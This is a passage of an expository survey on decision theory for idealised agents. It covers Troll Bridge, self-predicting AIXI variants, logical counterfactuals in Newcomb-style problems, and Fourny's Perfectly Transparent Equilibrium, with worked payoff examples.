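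The last defence is strongest for the agent that acts only on proofs. Its program cannot weigh risks, so a designer who wants it to cross has to build a different agent. The probabilistic agent can weigh risks, but the argument makes it certain of the outcome before it can do so. Demski also regards the probabilistic agent's case as the clearer mistake.

Another objection is that a real agent doesn't know everything its beliefs imply. If "provable" means only "provable within the agent's search", the usual form of Löb's theorem doesn't apply. Demski thinks it is enough that the agent respects the proofs it finds and eventually finds this one. Critch's version of the theorem for bounded proofs makes this plausible when the search limit is large, but someone would still have to check it for each agent.

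Spurious proofs can make an agent without the diagonal step reject the better option, but an agent with the step can still reject it in Troll Bridge. Demski considers looking for a completely different account of hypothetical actions, but also suggests that Troll Bridge may be too hard.

### Agents that include themselves in their predictions

Work published in 2025 studies self-prediction in agents that learn about the world from scratch. Most of it starts from AIXI, an idealised agent that Marcus Hutter described in 2000. AIXI considers every computable environment, gives more weight to simpler ones, and plans to get the most reward. It treats its own choices as coming from outside the environment. AIXI is not computable, so it doesn't consider environments that contain another AIXI.

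In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) examine the most direct way to model the agent as part of the world it predicts. Their "joint AIXI" predicts its own actions and percepts (observations and rewards) as a single alternating sequence. It evaluates an action by conditioning on it, as in evidential decision theory.

They prove that this model can fail in a very simple environment, where the agent outputs a 0 or a 1 and receives the same number as its reward. For some sequences of actions, the probability the model assigns to the whole series of correct rewards falls towards 0, while AIXI's own model keeps it above a fixed positive number. But the proof lets an adversary choose the actions, and no program could generate the adversary's sequence. Nobody knows whether joint AIXI would ever choose such a sequence.

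The result also depends on the fact that the model's probabilities for the next symbol can add up to less than 1. This happens because some of the programs it considers never produce another symbol. With the probabilities rescaled to add up to 1, the model learns to predict every deterministic computable environment, whatever actions the adversary chooses. Wyeth and Hutter leave open whether this extends to environments with chance events.

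They think more highly of an earlier version of AIXI that uses a reflective oracle, because the oracle lets the agent predict its own behaviour. They think its main limitation is that it still assumes unlimited computation.

In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) develop a fuller theory of agents that predict their own actions. Each hypothesis their agent considers is a "universe", which describes both how the agent behaves and how everything else responds. The agent uses these hypotheses to assign a probability to its next action and, for each possible action, a probability to what it will observe next. When choosing, it ignores its prediction of its own action and looks for the course of action with the highest expected reward, conditioning on each action along the way.

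Because the agent conditions on its actions, it treats what it does as evidence about what similar agents do. If it has learned that an identical copy acts as it does, it expects a higher payoff from cooperating with that copy in a prisoner's dilemma, so it cooperates. Slepnev's 2010 agent also cooperates with its copy, but it needs a proof that their actions are the same. Meulemans and colleagues' agents don't need to read each other's source code, and their expectations can also be affected by similarities to agents that aren't identical to them.

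The agent's predictions converge on the true probabilities if its hypotheses include the true universe. Including it is hard because the true universe contains the agent, whose behaviour depends on its hypotheses. Meulemans and colleagues do so with either reflective oracles or a new construction, the reflective universal inductor, which can predict universes containing agents that use it. They prove that such an inductor exists.

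They also require a "grain of uncertainty", which means the agent never gives probability 0 to any finite history or to any action after it. Otherwise conditioning on an action might again mean dividing by 0. Including one hypothesis on which everything happens at random is enough to meet this requirement. The conditional probabilities are then well defined, but not necessarily accurate.

For example, suppose an agent is choosing between the $5 and $10 notes and has two hypotheses left. It assigns 99.9% probability to a universe in which it always takes the $5 and gets $5, and 0.1% to a universe in which its actions are random and every choice pays $0, $1, $5 or $10 with equal probability. Taking the $10 is impossible in the first universe, so when the agent conditions on taking it, only the random universe remains, and the expected payoff is (0 + 1 + 5 + 10) / 4 = $4. Taking the $5 has an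 expected payoff of almost exactly $5, so the agent takes it, and its prediction of its own action is correct.

The convergence theorem allows this because it covers only the history that actually occurs, in which the agent never takes the $10. Meulemans and colleagues therefore prove in general only that their agents approach a "subjective" equilibrium, in which each agent does what is best according to its own beliefs. The agents approach an equilibrium based on the true similarities between them only under additional conditions.

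## Whether full knowledge leaves only one option (from 2015)

An agent can predict its own action correctly and still misjudge the actions it won't take. In the MIRI report *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) ask which actions a deterministic decision procedure could have taken, given that it selects exactly one in a deterministic environment. They set this question aside to concentrate on how to describe a world where a deterministic part of the environment does something it doesn't actually do. In their view, no satisfactory theory of this exists.

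If the agent's description of the world is accurate enough, every action it doesn't take has probability 0, and the evidential formula is undefined for that action. Adding some uncertainty can make the problem worse. Soares and Fallenstein imagine an agent that is almost certain to take the worse of two actions, and will take the better one only if cosmic rays hit it. If it supposes that it takes the better action, it infers that its hardware is damaged and that it should pay a large sum to have itself reset, so the better action looks worse to it.

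Causal decision theory cuts the action off from its causes and changes it directly. But an accurate description of a computer lists transistors, and none of them is "the action". A simpler model with a single node for the action may leave out something important, such as the risk of overheating the machine with an action that takes a lot of computation.

### Seeing the million

In *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals* (2019), Chris Leong says that if a problem describes an agent and its world completely, the agent has no alternatives, because only one action is consistent with the description. The agent should take that action, and the problem is trivial. Leong thinks this happens more often than people expect, since knowing that an agent maximises utility is enough to predict what it will do unless its options tie. Levi denied that a deliberating agent may assume its own rationality, whereas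 Leong allows the assumption but says it leaves nothing to decide.

Leong's main example is a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent. One contains $1,000. A perfect predictor puts $1,000,000 in the other if and only if it predicts that the agent, on seeing the million, would take that box alone. Suppose the agent sees the million. The predictor must have predicted that the agent would take only that box, and since the predictor is never wrong, the agent will do so. The agent can work this out without consulting its preferences or its source code.

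A causal decision theorist who sees a total of $1,001,000 in the two boxes would rather take both. But a perfect predictor never shows the million to an agent that would take both boxes.

The problem stops being trivial if the predictor can make mistakes. Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time, and that any agent that finds the second box empty takes both. An agent that would leave the $1,000 on seeing the million gets, on average, 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010. An agent that would take both gets 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000. Agents that leave the $1,000 do far better on average, although any agent looking at a full box would get $1,000 more by taking both.

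In the discussion of Leong's later post, *Open Box Newcomb's Problem* (2019), a reader offered a short program to show that taking both boxes is consistent even with a perfect predictor. Leong replied that the usual statement of the problem puts the agent itself in front of the full box and doesn't suggest that it might be a simulation. If the agent might be the predictor's simulation, it can see a full box and take both, and the real agent will then find the box empty. Leong accepts this reading but thinks that anyone who adopts it should admit they have changed the problem. The predictor may also foresee the choice by general reasoning, without simulating anyone.

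### Erasing an assumption

"What should the agent do?" can mean "Which actions fit the description?" or "Which action is best among alternatives that we construct?" In *Reference Post* (2020), Leong defines trivial problems and calls these two readings the Triviality Perspective and the Counterfactual Perspective. Leong proposes turning a trivial problem into one with alternatives by erasing an assumption, so that more than one action is consistent with the rest.

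With transparent boxes, Leong erases what the agent will do, and therefore also the fact that it sees the million. This leaves two consistent stories: either the agent is the kind that takes one box, sees the million and gets it, or it is the kind that takes both, sees an empty box and gets $1,000. The agent should therefore take one box. A causal decision theorist's alternative isn't consistent in this way, because the agent is the one-box kind right up to the decision and then takes both.

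Leong treats the five-and-ten problem similarly. An agent that believes it maximises money has only one option, the $10. If it forgets everything about itself except that it takes the $5 with some probability p, it can compare the possible values of p. Its expected payoff is 5p + 10(1 − p) = 10 − 5p, which is highest when p = 0. This agent doesn't need to explore, and it can't derive a spurious proof from knowledge of its own action. Leong describes the diagonal step as a trick that lets an agent act as though it had forgotten something.

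Deciding how much to erase is harder when the agent has later choices to make. Suppose an agent that takes one box will then choose between $1,000 and $2,000, and an agent that takes both will choose between nothing and $10,000,000. If we erase everything about how the agent decides, we can't assume that it will choose the $10,000,000, so taking both boxes has no definite value. Leong solves this by comparing complete plans. The best plan that starts with taking one box yields $1,002,000, and the best that starts with taking both yields $10,001,000.

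One reader objected that agents should sometimes consider an action that contradicts what they know. In the reader's example, a perfect predictor cooks you only dinners it predicts you will eat. If it serves you a pudding you dislike, you can infer that you will eat it. You should still be disposed to refuse, because then the predictor never serves it. The reader thought part of the purpose of a decision is to make bad outcomes inconsistent.

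Leong asked which inconsistent actions such an agent should consider, since a complete description rules out all but one. The reader replied that a program already has a list of possible outputs, and that "forgetting" has so many free parameters that it hardly reduces the problem. The second point is serious because the answer depends on what we erase, and consistency alone isn't enough to decide what to erase. In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, for example, we could keep the fact that the agent sees the million and erase the assumption that the predictor is perfect. Both actions would then be consistent, and taking both boxes would pay $1,000 more.

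Leong came to doubt part of the proposal too. *Open Box Newcomb's Problem* calls the need to forget that you have seen the full box a shaky part of the approach, and says it is no longer the best way to frame the situation.

An earlier post, *Logical Counterfactuals & the Cooperation Game* (2018), shows how the alternatives an agent considers depend on what it knows. Two players each choose A or B, and each gets 10 if both choose A and nothing otherwise. The first player will in fact choose A. If the second player learns only that they will both make the same choice, it compares the outcome where both choose A with the one where both choose B. If it learns only that the first player will choose A, it holds that choice fixed and compares its own choices of A and B. Only the second player's knowledge differs between these two cases. If it learns both facts, A is the only choice consistent with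 them and the problem is trivial.

### The student and the beach

*Reference Post* applies the two perspectives to a student who has an exam in a week and can either study or go to the beach. He reasons that the past already determines whether he will pass and that he can't change this, so he may as well go to the beach.

The student's argument combines two perspectives by assuming that he has one possible result but two possible choices. He has only one possible result if we consider only what actually happens, and then he has only one possible choice too. If we consider alternatives, he has two choices and two possible results, because studying makes him more likely to pass.

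This explains the student's mistake, but it doesn't settle which facts should vary with a choice. Studying helps cause the result, so even a causal decision theorist will tell him to study. In Newcomb's problem, the choice doesn't cause the contents of the opaque box, and people disagree about whether to hold them fixed.

### Deciding as finding out

Shminux, a LessWrong contributor, goes further and denies that decisions change anything. *Decisions are not about changing the world* (2018) compares us to passengers in a car who watch the landscape, predict what will come next and mistake their predictions for steering. On this view, when we make a decision, we discover which possible world is the actual one.

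Shminux lists the possible worlds and compares their payoffs. With a perfect predictor, Newcomb's problem has one world where the agent takes one box and gets $1,000,000, and another where it takes both and gets $1,000. Making the boxes transparent doesn't change the list. When twins who reason identically play a prisoner's dilemma, there is one world where both cooperate and each gets $1,000,000, and another where both defect and each gets $1,000. Shminux leaves out a world where only one twin cooperates, since it is no more possible than a world where 1 = 2.

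But a complete description of the twins would also rule out one of the two remaining worlds. Shminux can list both because the problem doesn't say what program the twins run. The method is therefore applied to a problem that already omits the information Leong would erase.

A reader objected that real cars have real steering wheels, and that we readily say a driverless car decided to do something. In the discussion of *Logical Counterfactuals & the Cooperation Game*, another reader argued that an agent that only tries to find out which world it is in will miss chances to gain utility. An agent that finds out by comparing the worlds and acting on the comparison needn't miss any, because it does the same calculation as a maximiser. But an agent that waits to observe which world is actual hasn't made the comparison, and may end up in the worse world as a result.

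### Changing the source code

Jessica Taylor begins *Two alternatives to logical counterfactuals* (2020) with a robot that learns that its source code is "A". It has to take action X or action Y, and it takes X. Later it simulates A on the observations it had when it chose, and finds that A outputs X. The robot remembers thinking that it could have taken Y. If that was right, there must be a possible world where A outputs Y from the same observations. But A's output is a fixed mathematical fact, so this world is logically contradictory. Writers call such a world a logical counterfactual, and Taylor wants to do without them.

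Her first alternative, counterfactual nonrealism, holds that there is no fact about what would have happened if the robot had taken Y. Before it acted, the robot didn't know what it would do, so it could ask what followed from X and what followed from Y. Once it knows that it took X, asking this is no longer useful. Taylor saw two problems with this view. Two agents that have done different amounts of calculation may disagree about whether a third agent chose well. And an agent that becomes sure of its action too early can draw spurious conclusions about the other actions.

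Taylor came to prefer her other alternative, policy-dependent source code. A policy assigns an action to every possible history of observations, and one program can't implement two policies. If the robot had been disposed to take Y on seeing that its code was A, it would have had different code and would never have seen A. Supposing that the robot takes Y therefore changes its code as well as its action, so no contradiction arises. Taylor claims that this also makes the diagonal step unnecessary. A proof that A outputs X doesn't establish what would follow if the robot took Y, because its code then wouldn't be A.

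The drawback is that what the robot observes now depends on what it would do later. If its code had been B, its programmers would have written B, so something in the past would have been different too. Philosophers face a similar choice about people in a deterministic world. *Gallow on causal counterfactuals without miracles and backtracking* discusses a 2023 attempt to hold that a different choice would neither have broken a law of nature nor required a different beginning of the universe. The writer isn't convinced that it succeeds.

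A reader of Taylor's post objected that a world where the agent has different code may be too different from the real one to guide a decision. Suppose an agent has learned over many rounds that going left pays $10 and going right pays $5. To evaluate going right, it must imagine a world that produced a program that goes right despite this experience. In that world, going right might pay $100. The agent could then keep going right in the real world because going right pays well in some of the worlds it imagines.

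Taylor replied that it is even stranger to suppose that a program that really maximises this payoff goes right. An agent that goes right should conclude that it isn't such a program. That conclusion is plausible, but it doesn't show that the agent can still expect $5 for going right, which is what it needs to know. Another reader suggested changing the code as little as possible, by using a copy of A that differs only in outputting Y in this situation. Taylor accepted this as one version of her proposal. The copy would keep the payoff for going right close to the real one, but she admitted that an agent in Troll Bridge might be punished for crossing because of a special case in its code.

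### Having a description and knowing what follows from it

Slepnev's 2010 agent has the source code of itself and its world and still compares several actions. This doesn't contradict Leong, because the two mean different things by full knowledge. Slepnev's agent has a complete description but hasn't worked out everything that follows from it, whereas Leong's observer has. Similarly, a chess player can know the rules and the position, which together determine whether White can force a win, and still not know whether White can.

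A reader of *Logical Counterfactuals & the Cooperation Game* makes the same point with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that change by fixed rules and can carry out computations. A world built on this grid could contain a computer with an exact, compressed description of the whole world, including itself. The world is deterministic and the computer has complete information, but it still has to work out what that information implies. The reader concludes that a theory of alternatives should depend on what the agent can infer, not on whether its world is deterministic.

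Leong allows for this by excepting cases with "issues with unprovability". An ordinary halting program's action is provable, but the program may have to act before it could find the proof. The problem is then trivial for an observer with enough time but still open for the program. Leong and the reader who proposed the dinner example otherwise disagree about whose problem it is. Leong wants to judge, from outside, an agent already in its world. The reader starts with a designer who has a world with a gap in it and can choose which agent to put there. Once in place, the agent faces a completely specified world, but the designer had real alternatives.

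This doesn't help with the transparent boxes, because the agent there can deduce its action in a few short steps. If the agent applied the diagonal step to this deduction, it would take both boxes when it saw the million. A perfect predictor would foresee this and leave the second box empty, so the agent would get at most $1,000. An agent like Wei Dai's avoids this by choosing a complete rule without first updating on what it sees. It compares "take one box if I see the million", which yields $1,000,000, with "take both if I see the million", which yields $1,000.

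### An agent that knows everything

Baker thinks omniscient agents could not rationally deliberate, and slow calculation does not give them a reason to. The intuition behind his oracle case might rest on confusing what will happen with what must happen, so he also gives a formal argument. Suppose an omniscient and perfectly rational agent will mow the lawn.

1. She is certain that she will mow it, and that she will do so only if she decides to.
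2. Her certainty rests on evidence other than her deliberation, so she can't change it by making a decision.
3. A perfectly rational agent can't decide against mowing while she is certain that she will mow.
4. So she can't decide against mowing.
5. Without such a decision, the lawn could stay unmown only by luck, and in fact it won't.
6. So mowing the lawn is inevitable for her.

Baker concludes that she would be right to reason like a fatalist. Line 3 relies on her perfect rationality, which guarantees that her decisions and beliefs fit together. But a rational agent that wants money also can't decide to take the $5 instead of the $10, and we don't usually infer that it lacks the power to take the $5. Hieronymi's answer to the oracle case applies here too, since the argument shows only that she won't decide otherwise, not that she has no decision to make.

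One might let the agent set aside what she knows about her own action while she deliberates, much as Leong erases it. Baker compares this to a teacher who ignores what he knows about his students' taste in music when he marks their papers. The teacher has a good reason, because that knowledge is irrelevant and might bias him. But Michael Smith can't decide beforehand which of the ideal agent's knowledge is relevant, because his theory defines reasons by what she would choose with full knowledge.

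Baker also considers using an almost perfect agent instead. She could be ignorant of her own future actions, unable to control her desires by deliberating, or able to deliberate only by being inconsistent. These agents might give different advice, and he sees no principled way to choose between them. This is a problem for Smith's theory but not for agents in general, because a person or a program can deliberate well without knowing its own next action.

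### Players who foresee each other perfectly

Fourny (2017), in *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form*, drops the assumption behind Nash equilibrium that the other players would keep their strategies if one player changed its own. In every possible world, the players are rational and correctly predict one another, so if one had chosen differently, the others would have foreseen it. Like causal decision theory, Fourny's account uses statements about what would have happened, but it lets the prediction vary with the choice, so it recommends taking only one box in Newcomb's problem.

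Fourny finds the outcome of a game by elimination. In each round, we work out the highest payoff that each player can guarantee itself, counting only the outcomes that remain. We then remove every outcome that gives any player less than its guaranteed payoff. In the following prisoner's dilemma, Ann's payoff is listed first, then Bob's.

| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
|---|---|---|
| Ann cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
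| Ann defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each player can guarantee at least 1 by defecting, so we remove the two outcomes in which someone gets 0. That leaves mutual cooperation, which gives Ann and Bob 3 each, and mutual defection, which gives them 1 each. Either player can now guarantee 3 by cooperating, since the only remaining outcome in which they cooperate is mutual cooperation. We therefore remove mutual defection, which leaves only mutual cooperation.

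Fourny calls the surviving outcome the Perfectly Transparent Equilibrium. It extends Douglas Hofstadter's idea that ideally rational players in a symmetric game must all reach the same answer and should choose the strategy that is best if everyone uses it. Fourny's method also covers asymmetric games. A game has at most one such equilibrium, and no other outcome is better for one player without being worse for another.

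A conventional game theorist will reject the second round. If Bob is going to defect, Ann gets 0 by cooperating, not 3. The elimination ignores this possibility because it assumes that Bob would have foreseen her cooperation and chosen differently. Fourny notes that the description of Newcomb's problem doesn't determine whether a different choice would have meant a different prediction. So the result follows if predictions vary with choices, but someone who holds them fixed has no reason to accept it.

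Fourny adds that the players don't have to be perfect predictors. If both believe they are, both cooperate. But if only Ann believes it, she cooperates while Bob defects, and she gets 0. FairBot avoids this risk because it cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will.

The method also requires that no player is indifferent between two outcomes. Fourny suggests adding a little noise to break ties, but this gives the players preferences they don't have. Even without ties, some games have no equilibrium of this kind. Suppose Ann and Bob want to meet, but Ann prefers the café and Bob prefers the bar.

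| | Bob goes to the café | Bob goes to the bar |
|---|---|---|
| Ann goes to the café | 4, 3 | 2, 2 |
| Ann goes to the bar | 1, 1 | 3, 4 |

Each player can guarantee 2 by going to their own favourite place, so we remove the outcome that pays 1 to each. Ann can then guarantee 3 by going to the bar and Bob can guarantee 3 by going to the café, so we remove the outcome that pays 2 to each, leaving only the two meetings. Ann can now guarantee 4 by going to the café, which removes the meeting at the bar, and Bob can guarantee 4 by going to the bar, which removes the meeting at the café. No outcome is left, so the players can't both be rational and foresee each other perfectly in Fourny's sense.
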